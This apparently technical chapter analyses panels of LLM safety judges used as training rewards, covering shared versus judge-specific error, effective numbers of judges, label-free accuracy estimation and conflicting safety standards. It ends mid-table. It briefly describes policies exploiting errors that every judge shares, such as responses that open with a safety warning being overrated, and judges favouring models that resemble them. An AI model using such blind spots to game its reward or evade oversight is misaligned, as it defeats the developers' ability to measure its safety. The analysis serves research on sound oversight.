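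## Errors that all the judges share

Averaging several judges improves a reward only if they make different mistakes. If they all overrate responses that open with a safety warning, for example, the average overrates those responses too, and training reinforces that kind of opening.

### Shared and judge-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that averaging removes from the error that it leaves. In a simplified version of their model, the score that judge $j$ gives to response $i$ is

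$$X_{ij} = q_i + b_j + c_i + u_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the response's true quality, which for a safety reward means how safe it is, and $b_j$ is the judge's severity on this prompt. The shared error $c_i$ is the same for every judge, and the judge-specific error $u_{ij}$ includes noise between runs. The two errors are independent, and each averages zero over the responses that the policy might produce.

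Group centring removes severity, so the error in the average of $k$ judges is $c_i$ plus the average of their judge-specific errors. If the shared error has variance $\sigma_c^2$ and each judge-specific error has variance $\sigma_u^2$, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}.$$

More judges shrink only the last term.

Disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. Every score contains the same $q_i$ and $c_i$, and subtracting the judges' average from each score removes both. With severity also removed, only the judge-specific errors remain, and the expected disagreement is

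$$E[D] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\sigma_u^2.$$

The factor $(k-1)/k$ appears because the judges' average already contains a share of each judge's own error.

The same results can be written with a correlation. Two judges' errors have only $c_i$ in common, so their covariance is $\sigma_c^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is one judge's total error variance and $\rho = \sigma_c^2/\sigma^2$ is the correlation between two judges' errors, then

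$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right), \qquad E[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho).$$

If three judges' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.4, their average error has a variance of $1/3 + (2/3)(0.4) = 0.6$, and the expected disagreement is $(2/3)(1 - 0.4) = 0.4$.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
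|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two quantities always add up to the error variance of a single judge. So if several panels have judges that are equally accurate individually, the panel that disagrees least gives the least accurate reward. Disagreement also falls when the judges' own errors shrink, so a developer who sees it fall during training can't tell whether the reward has become better or worse.

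In the example with four responses and three judges, the residual variance of 1.67 estimates $\sigma_u^2$, and the variance between responses, 4.11, estimates the variance of $q_i + c_i$. The twelve scores do not determine how much of that 4.11 comes from true safety and how much from shared error.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove this for any panel. They take any explanation of the scores in terms of quality and error, and construct another that fits equally well.

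1. Choose a number $h_i$ for each response, with an average of zero over the responses.
2. Add $h_i$ to the response's true quality, making it $q_i + h_i$.
3. Subtract $h_i$ from its shared error, making it $c_i - h_i$.
4. The sum of the two is still $q_i + c_i$, so every judge's score stays the same.

Any statistic that a developer calculates from the scores also stays the same, including the disagreement, agreement coefficients and variance components. But the error in the average has changed by $h_i$, which can be arbitrarily large.

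Two explanations of the example show what is at stake. Both assume that the judge-specific errors cancel in the average.

| Response | Combined reward | Explanation 1: true safety | Shared error | Explanation 2: true safety | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | +3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

Under the second explanation, response 3 is as unsafe as response 4, and all three judges overrate it. Its true safety is two points below the group's average, yet GRPO makes responses like it more likely because its reward is one point above average. Judge B's low score for response 3 doesn't show which explanation is right, because that score may be an error by judge B.

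Scoring more responses or repeating the runs does not help, because the same substitution works for the additional scores. A new judge without the shared error would disagree with the others, but the scores would not show which were right. To learn more, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave.

### What an outside check adds

If an exact test gives the true quality $q_i$ of each response, the developer can subtract it from the judges' average score to get the average's error. But safety checks are rarely exact. An expert's label or a held-out judge's score is closer to $q_i + \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the check's own error. Subtracting that label or score from each judge's score adds the same $-\eta_i$ to every judge's apparent error, so the check's error looks like an error the judges share.

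Suppose three judges have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, so the true variance of their average error is 0.33. If that error is measured against an expert's ratings, which have an independent error variance of 0.4, its variance would appear to be 0.73. The judges would seem to share an error, although only the expert's mistake is common to all three comparisons. The variance among the judges' scores would still be 0.67, so their disagreement would not reveal the problem.

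A check can also err in the opposite direction and make the panel look more accurate than it is. If the same safety warning wrongly reassures the expert and the judges, subtracting the expert's rating from the judges' scores hides their shared error. A held-out judge that resembles the panel can hide shared errors in the same way.

Two checks can solve the problem of noise. If their errors are $\eta_i$ and $\eta'_i$, the developer measures the panel's average error $\bar e_i$ against each of them, multiplies the two results for each response and averages the products:

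$$E[(\bar e_i - \eta_i)(\bar e_i - \eta'_i)] = \text{Var}(\bar e_i).$$

The terms with $\eta_i$ or $\eta'_i$ average to zero if the checks' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, where these errors were independent by construction, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the correct value of 0.625 however noisy the checks were.

Such checks are harder to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must have measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts, which are closer to most safety judgments. Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a held-out judge. For a safety panel that scores software agents, the scores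 might be checked against a log showing whether the agent deleted a protected file and against an expert's reading of the conversation.

The estimate also needs a lot of data to come with a guarantee. For the mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a typical error variance of 0.017. The guaranteed upper limit was about 0.61 higher, and shrinking that margin to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

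Some shared errors can be detected without labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 open-weight models pairs of claims in which exactly one claim was true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, so counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. A panel of safety judges could be tested in the same way by having each judge assess "this response gives working instructions" and "this response does not give working instructions" separately.

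The minimum can be far below the true rate. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the minimum covered 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. The rest included cases in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as judging both claims correctly. On three of the four datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions proved only 2% to 11% to be false.

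### High reliability, low accuracy

A reliability coefficient counts shared error as signal. If all the acceptable judges make the error $c_i$ on response $i$, the response's universe score is $q_i + c_i$, not $q_i$.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, each of three judges has a judge-specific error variance of 1, and the shared error is independent of true quality. The relative coefficient is then

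$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1 + \sigma_c^2}{1 + \sigma_c^2 + 1/3},$$

while the squared correlation between the reward and true quality is

$$\text{Corr}(R, q)^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_c^2 + 1/3}.$$

| Shared-error variance | Relative coefficient | Squared correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.19 |

The coefficient rises from 0.75, just under the common threshold of 0.8, to an apparently excellent 0.94, while the share of the reward's variance that true quality explains falls from three quarters to less than a fifth. Adding judges would not fix this. With a shared-error variance of 4, an unlimited number of judges would raise the coefficient to 1 but would raise the share explained by true quality only from 0.19 to 0.20.

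Under the same assumptions about the errors, the formula that Zheng and colleagues use for the sign of an advantage shows how shared error affects training. In a group of eight responses, one whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the correct sign about 97% of the time without shared error, but only about 70% of the time with a shared-error variance of 4.

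### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's. Independent judges have an average error variance of $\sigma^2/k$, so equating this with the panel's gives

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples of people who resemble each other, such as members of one household. Three judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to $3/1.8 = 1.67$ independent ones. As the panel grows, the equivalent number approaches $1/\rho$, so a panel with this correlation can never match more than 2.5 independent judges.

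The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors. The correlation between their scores can't replace it, because good judges' scores are correlated whenever the responses differ in quality. Estimating the effective number of judges therefore requires an outside check on their scores, and faults in that check affect the estimate. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, but they measured the errors against another model, whose own mistakes would lower the estimate.

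Repeated votes from one model add little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, errors within juries made up of copies of a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions of these juries' accuracy were always within two percentage points when they used the measured correlation, but were typically off by eight or nine when they assumed independent errors.

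### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges did a language inference task, which has no direct connection with safety. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the reference answer was the most common choice among 100 human annotators.

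The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of these and wrong on the other 29. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right almost every time. Accuracy on the pairs where they disagreed was 63.1%, so disagreement did indicate that a question was hard.

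Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine judges differed from the reference on 51 pairs, though not always in the same way, and on 22 of these no answer was chosen by at least half of the annotators. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

| Test | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
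|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Language inference, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

RewardBench includes some safety questions, but Kohli does not report them separately. Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels or the randomness of the sampling left the effective number on the main set between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

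Weighting the judges differently recovered little of the lost accuracy. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised accuracy on the main set only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Across the four tests, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but reduced accuracy on the explanation task from 88.7% to 86.2%.

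A much larger panel was no better by this measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent ones on similar tasks. But the number depends on what counts as an error. When they compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among human annotators, the same judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people.

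### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

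On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes about 7 percentage points more often, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who builds a panel from the most accurate models available may therefore be choosing the ones whose errors overlap most.

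Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. They also found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

These studies don't establish why the errors coincide. Models may learn the same misconceptions from similar training data, or some questions may have a wrong answer plausible enough to mislead every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

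Judges can also appear to share errors when the reference labels are wrong, because accurate judges will agree on an answer that the labels mark as incorrect. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge that works differently from a prompted language model made 83 confident errors, measured against the reference labels. The median verdict of three language models matched that judge's verdict on 82 of them. Either the judge shared the language models' errors despite its different design, or many of the labels were wrong.

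A judge can also share errors with the model it scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In reinforcement learning, such a judge would reward the policy for mistakes they share. The risk should be greatest when the policy is its own judge, as in one of the safety methods described earlier.

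### Estimating accuracy without labels

The identification limit does not rule out methods that add an assumption. The oldest in common use is the Dawid–Skene method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 to combine reports from several observers. It estimates how often each judge gives each verdict to safe and unsafe responses, and the probability that each response is safe.

It usually starts from the majority verdicts and treats them as provisional labels. It then estimates each judge's error rates against those labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the apparently better judges, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In the second of these steps, the probability that a response with verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_k$ has the true label $t$ is

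$$P(t \mid v_1, \dots, v_k) \propto P(t)\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(v_j \mid t).$$

Multiplying the judges' probabilities is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Shared errors violate this assumption, so when the judges agree, the combined probability is more extreme than their accuracy justifies.

For example, suppose judges A and C are copies of one model that is right 80% of the time, while judge B is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them. Half of the responses are unsafe, and each judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses. A and C always agree, and B agrees with them on $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of responses. If all three judges are assumed to err independently, the best explanation for this agreement is that A and C are always right and B is right 74% of the time. The method would therefore give the least weight to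 B, the most accurate judge.

Gorbett and colleagues found this problem in practice when they used Dawid–Skene to estimate the highest rate at which two models could accept the same false claim. On claims about film reviews, the measured rate exceeded the estimated maximum for about two thirds of model pairs.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, replace independence with a different assumption. Their method allows for confounders, which are features other than quality, such as length, that affect several judges at once. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how two judges are related after accounting for all the others, and splits it into two parts:

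$$\Theta = S - L.$$

$S$ contains direct links between particular judges and should be mostly zeros. $L$ contains the influence of a few hidden factors that reach many judges. One version of CARE takes the strongest factor in $L$ to be quality and weights the judges by their connection to it. Another version, for categories and preferences, divides the judges into three groups that are independent of each other once the hidden factors are accounted for. It uses the relationships among the three groups to estimate typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder.

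For the first version, Zhao and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered if they are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns. If every judge responds to a safety warning exactly as it responds to real safety, the scores contain only the sum $q_i + c_i$, and no method can separate the two terms. Even when the patterns differ, choosing the strongest factor fails if the shared error varies more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the right factor, which means relying on the outside check again.

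They tested the methods with 11 to 20 small models as judges. Two of the datasets are close to safety scoring. In PKU-SAFER, the judges decide which of two responses is safer, and in CivilComments, the judges decide whether an online comment is toxic.

| Method | PKU-SAFER | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| Plain average | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Dawid–Skene | 54.8% | 73.5% |
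| CARE, strongest factor | 69.0% | 77.8% |
| CARE, three groups | 73.1% | 74.9% |

Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on toxicity but was only slightly better than chance at identifying the safer response. Which version of CARE did better also depended on the dataset, and a developer without labels could not have known which to use. In a small test on mathematics, Afrin and Shihab found no clear difference between CARE and a plain average.

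### Whether diverse judges help

Combining judges can help even when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed each one alone. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

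The gain from combining judges depends on which judges are used. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which compared models' ratings of debate speeches with people's, reports that combining weak judges improved the result by about five points, while combining strong ones made no difference. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make more similar mistakes.

A different family is a poor guarantee of independence. Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Less correlation is also not enough if the new judge is less accurate. If two judges pass shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the unsafe responses and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both pass a share

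$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe responses and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 3.7% of unsafe responses. Replacing one of them with a judge that misses 25% lowers the correlation to 0.1 in this example, but the share that both miss is then 3.8%. Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they read models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation fell and that share rose slightly.

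Choosing judges by their measured errors works better. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of their judges and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, including two that used toxicity data, they found a panel that was more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy but largely duplicated other judges on the panel. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

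This kind of selection requires reference labels, though perhaps not many. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after 200 to 300 labelled items. A safety panel would need more, because if 1% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 300 contains only about three unsafe ones. The sample also has to include responses that every judge passed, preferably on prompts that tend to elicit harm. Labelling only the responses that some judge flagged would take less work, but it would miss the unsafe ones that no judge caught.

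## When judges mean different things by "safe"

The error formulas so far assume that each response has one true level of safety, which judges estimate with varying accuracy. Judges can also disagree because they define safety differently.

Suppose someone who takes a blood-pressure drug asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is a good choice for back pain. The chatbot explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, suggests paracetamol instead, gives the maximum daily adult dose and recommends checking with a pharmacist. All of this is accurate. One judge fails the response because a chatbot should not give individual medical advice. Another passes it because the advice is correct and cautious. The judges mean different things by "safe", so running them again or having a doctor confirm the dose would not settle the disagreement.

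### Three causes of disagreement

Judges that share a standard can still disagree if one applies it wrongly. Two judges might both count accurate medical advice as safe, but one might wrongly treat a correct dose as too high. A reference book would show which judge is right.

The judges in the example agree on every fact about the response but have different standards, so the developer has to decide which standard the reward should follow.

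The case may also be ambiguous under a standard that both judges accept. A rule against individual medical advice may not specify whether repeating a dose printed on every packet counts. Or the conversation may omit a relevant fact, such as whether the user has liver disease.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An outside check contradicts one judge, or a judge's verdict changes when only the wording of the response does | More accurate judges, or more judges with independent errors |
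| Different standards | Each judge keeps giving the same reason, and disagreement shrinks when all judges get the same explicit rule | Choose a standard and write it into the instructions |
| Ambiguous case | Careful people who apply the same rule also split | Clarify the rule, supply the missing context or leave the response out of the update |

All three causes raise the response-by-judge interaction, so variance components cannot distinguish them. A constant difference in strictness is easier to find and correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models grade student essays. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although all the models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Calibrating the models on a sample of human-scored essays removed these constant differences but not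 the disagreements about particular essays.

An explicit rule helps only if the judges can follow it, and even a judge built to apply whatever policy it is given makes errors. Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model that reads the safety policy along with the response, using pairs of strict and lenient guidelines. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 94.6% on one benchmark of changeable policies and 75.8% on another.

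People disagree about safety too. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023) collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After 19 careless raters were removed, 104 remained, each of whom had rated every conversation. Their majority verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's label, which five other experts had verified, on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did.

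Individual slips largely cancel out in a majority vote of 104 people, and random errors would not explain why the differences are so lopsided. The raters may have shared an error by missing dangers that the experts recognised. They may also have considered some violations of the experts' guidelines harmless. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from rater error and poor task design.

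### Six judges and six criteria

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether language models share a standard of safety, using 356 queries. Of these, 300 asked for decisions or advice in regulated areas, such as whether a person qualifies for a credit card. These were 50 original queries and five variants of each, with names, places and currencies changed. The other 56 concerned violence, extremism, self-harm and crime.

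GPT-4o-mini answered every query, and Google Translate turned the English queries and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six models then gave each answer a yes/no verdict on six criteria. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o-mini itself. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the judges for the English answers, with the percentage of matching verdicts in brackets.

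| Criterion | Regulated advice | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain its answer? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

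The pattern was similar in the other languages. Alpha for safety ranged from −0.04 to −0.01 on regulated advice and from 0.42 to 0.61 on overt harm. (The published figures for French and Farsi on regulated advice are identical for all six criteria, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Most of the disagreement about regulated advice came from one judge, Claude Haiku, which failed most of these answers and explained that a language model should not give such advice. Its safety verdicts matched another judge's only 45% of the time, averaged across languages. The other five judges matched each other about 93% of the time, a figure inferred from the published averages.

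Haiku's reading of the instructions is at least defensible, because the instructions to all six judges gave "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" as an example of unsafe content. A majority vote would have overruled that reading. Removing Haiku would not give the panel a shared standard. The other five judges passed most answers and rarely flagged the same ones, so their kappas with each other averaged only about 0.07.

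The study also found plain errors. In one case, GPT-4o-mini responded to a woman's financial details with a single sentence predicting a credit score between 700 and 750. Gemini called the English version safe but the Hindi translation unsafe because the Hindi lacked an explanation or disclaimer, although the English lacked them too. Different standards between judges cannot explain this, because the same judge gave opposite verdicts on the same content.

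In some cells, verdicts overlapped almost perfectly but alpha was near zero. The judges agreed 99.19% of the time on whether the Telugu answers to regulated queries were refusals, but alpha was 0.05. These figures imply only about eight "refusal" verdicts among roughly 1,800. The English alpha of 0.40 is based on three or four such verdicts. When the researchers compared Command A's verdicts across the six languages, overlap on refusal was 99.89% and alpha was 0.00, which is what a single "refusal" verdict in 1,800 would produce. With so few refusals, neither overlap nor alpha is much evidence about the judges.

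The answers also partly explain why the judges agreed more on violence. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those queries or gave standard disclaimers, and judges can easily recognise a refusal as safe. They might agree less about a detailed answer on the history of a bombing. The study had no reference labels, so it measures consistency and cannot show which judge was right. The regulated queries were mostly about finance, hiring and visas, so applying the result to medical advice is an extrapolation.

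### Judges as a sample or as a fixed set

The reliability coefficients calculated earlier treat the panel as a random sample of acceptable judges. If Haiku consistently fails responses that give regulated advice and other judges do not, that difference is response-by-judge interaction, which the coefficients count as error.

A developer may instead have chosen each judge for its particular standard. One judge might represent medical accuracy, another the law on regulated advice and another the company's own policy. No other judges could replace them, so they form a fixed set. A response's universe score is then its average over these judges with unlimited runs, and the reliability coefficient becomes

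$$E\rho^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{i:p} + \sigma^2_{ij:p}/n_j}{\sigma^2_{i:p} + \sigma^2_{ij:p}/n_j + \sigma^2_{r:ijp}/(n_j n_r)}.$$

The interaction has moved from the error to the signal. Only noise between runs still counts as error.

In the example with four responses and three judges, the variance between responses is 4.11 and the residual is 1.67. We cannot tell from a single run how much of the residual is interaction, but we can calculate the effect of the choice for several possible amounts.

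| Interaction | Noise between runs | Coefficient, judges as a sample | Coefficient, judges as a fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.47 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In the last row, judge B gives response 3 a score of 3 every time, while judges A and C always give it a 9. The same three judges would therefore reproduce their average of 7 exactly, so 1.00 is the correct coefficient for their repeatability. Three other judges might give a different average, which is reflected in the coefficient of 0.88.

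Treating the judges as fixed also removes differences in their severity from the absolute error, because the same strict and lenient judges always take part. With an interaction of 0.47, the absolute coefficient rises from 0.73 to 0.91.

Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, show the same effect in data from Norwegian schools. Two raters scored 419 pupils' texts on eight scales, such as vocabulary and punctuation. The absolute coefficient was 0.89 when the researchers treated the scales as a sample of possible scales and 0.95 when they treated them as fixed. They warn against fixing a facet, such as the scales, just to get a higher coefficient, since the choice depends on what the score is meant to represent. Eight scales might cover everything that matters in teaching pupils to write in their first language, but only some of what matters in writing generally.

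For a safety reward, the choice depends on the claim the developer wants to make. A developer who claims that the reward reflects what competent safety judges think must treat the judges as a sample. The fixed coefficient indicates only whether this panel would give the same rewards again. That matters when the panel itself defines the policy, or when the developer wants to know how much of an update is due to noise. Neither coefficient indicates whether the panel's standard is good.

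The judges are a sample if the developer would replace an unavailable judge with any capable model given the same instructions. Judges do become unavailable, and a provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's during the study. A judge can also change while its role stays the same. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity, in one case by 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who treats hosted models as a fixed set should therefore rescore some reference responses regularly.

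A developer could also combine the two approaches by setting three standards and having several models apply each one. The developer would then treat disagreement between standards as part of the signal and disagreement between models applying the same standard as error.

### Testing whether judges measure one thing

Multivariate generalizability theory gives each response a separate universe score for each fixed standard, instead of averaging the standards immediately. It then estimates how strongly these universe scores are correlated. For standards $v$ and $w$, the correlation is

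$$\rho_{vw} = \frac{\sigma_{vw}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_v\,\sigma^2_w}},$$

where $\sigma_{vw}$ is the covariance of the universe scores, and $\sigma^2_v$ and $\sigma^2_w$ are their variances. Noise makes scores vary more, which lowers an ordinary correlation. This calculation leaves the noise out of the variances. A value near 1 means that the two standards rank the responses alike and differ only through noise, while a clearly lower value means that they differ in a stable way.

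In the example, the scores from judges A and B have a correlation of 0.59. If noise between runs has a variance of 1.2 for each judge, correcting for it raises the correlation to 0.71. The same correction raises the correlation between judges A and C from 0.99 to 1.32, which is impossible for a true correlation and shows that four responses are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Huebner and colleagues had 419 texts, so they could estimate the correlations much better. Two of their eight scales had a corrected correlation of 1.00, so they ranked the pupils identically. Another scale, apparently the one for spelling, had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.65 with the rest. A weighted average of all eight scales still had an absolute coefficient of 0.92 with a single rater, which shows that a combined score can be highly reliable even when its parts measure different things.

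A low corrected correlation does not show why two judges differ, since one of them may make the same errors repeatedly. A high corrected correlation can come from errors the judges share, and it does not show whether either judge can separate one aspect of safety from another.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for this in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. For a safety panel, the traits are criteria and the methods are judges. Suppose two judges score many responses for harmful detail and for missing warnings, with these invented results.

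| Scores compared | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Same criterion, different judges | 0.45 and 0.40 |
| Different criteria, same judge | 0.70 and 0.65 |
| Different criteria, different judges | 0.35 and 0.30 |

Campbell and Fiske call agreement between different methods on the same trait convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires this agreement to be stronger than the correlations between different traits. The invented panel shows some convergence but lacks discriminant validity, because a judge's score for harmful detail predicts its own score for warnings better than it predicts the other judge's score for harmful detail. Each judge's overall assessment of the response seems to influence both of its scores.

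Psychologists call this a halo effect. Sunkavalli found it in the scores a model gave to different aspects of an essay in one call. Scoring each aspect in a separate call halved the effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had each judge answer all six safety questions in a single call, so some of the judges' answers may also reflect a general impression.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies the matrix to language models' answers to personality questionnaires. For example, boldness scores on a new questionnaire should correlate with openness scores on an established one, while scores for unrelated traits should not correlate.

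Passing both tests does not rule out errors that all the judges share.

### When majorities contradict each other

Splitting safety into criteria creates another problem, even if every judge reasons perfectly. Suppose a response is unsafe if it contains instructions specific enough to follow and the conversation lacks a legitimate context.

| | Operational detail? | No legitimate context? | Unsafe? |
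|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the definition correctly. Two of the three find operational detail, and two find no legitimate context, so applying the definition to the majority findings makes the response unsafe. But only one judge finds both, so the other two conclude that the response is safe.

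List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court with three judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The court can vote on each question and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly. List and Pettit call the first approach premise-driven and the second conclusion-driven. The two can give different verdicts, a conflict that legal scholars had already named the doctrinal paradox.

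List and Pettit prove that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They consider any method that turns several people's yes/no judgments on connected questions into one set of collective judgments, and they require three conditions:

- The method works for every combination of individually consistent judgments.
- It gives no judge special weight.
- It treats every question in the same way, so that the collective answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to it.

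No method that meets all three conditions can guarantee collective judgments that are complete and logically consistent, so a developer has to give something up. One judge could have the final say. The panel could vote only on the two criteria and derive the verdict from them, which treats the questions differently. It could also leave a question undecided unless enough judges agree. With three questions, List and Pettit's rule requires support from more than two thirds of the judges, which here means all three. They are not unanimous on any question, so the response would get no verdict, and the developer could leave it out of the update. Narrower definitions may make the problem less frequent by bringing the judges' answers closer together.

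*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the accuracy of the two approaches, which is possible if each criterion has a correct answer. Suppose that each of three judges is right about each criterion 80% of the time and that their errors are independent.

| Response | Flagged by majorities on the criteria | Flagged by a majority of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Operational detail, no legitimate context (unsafe) | 80% | 70% |
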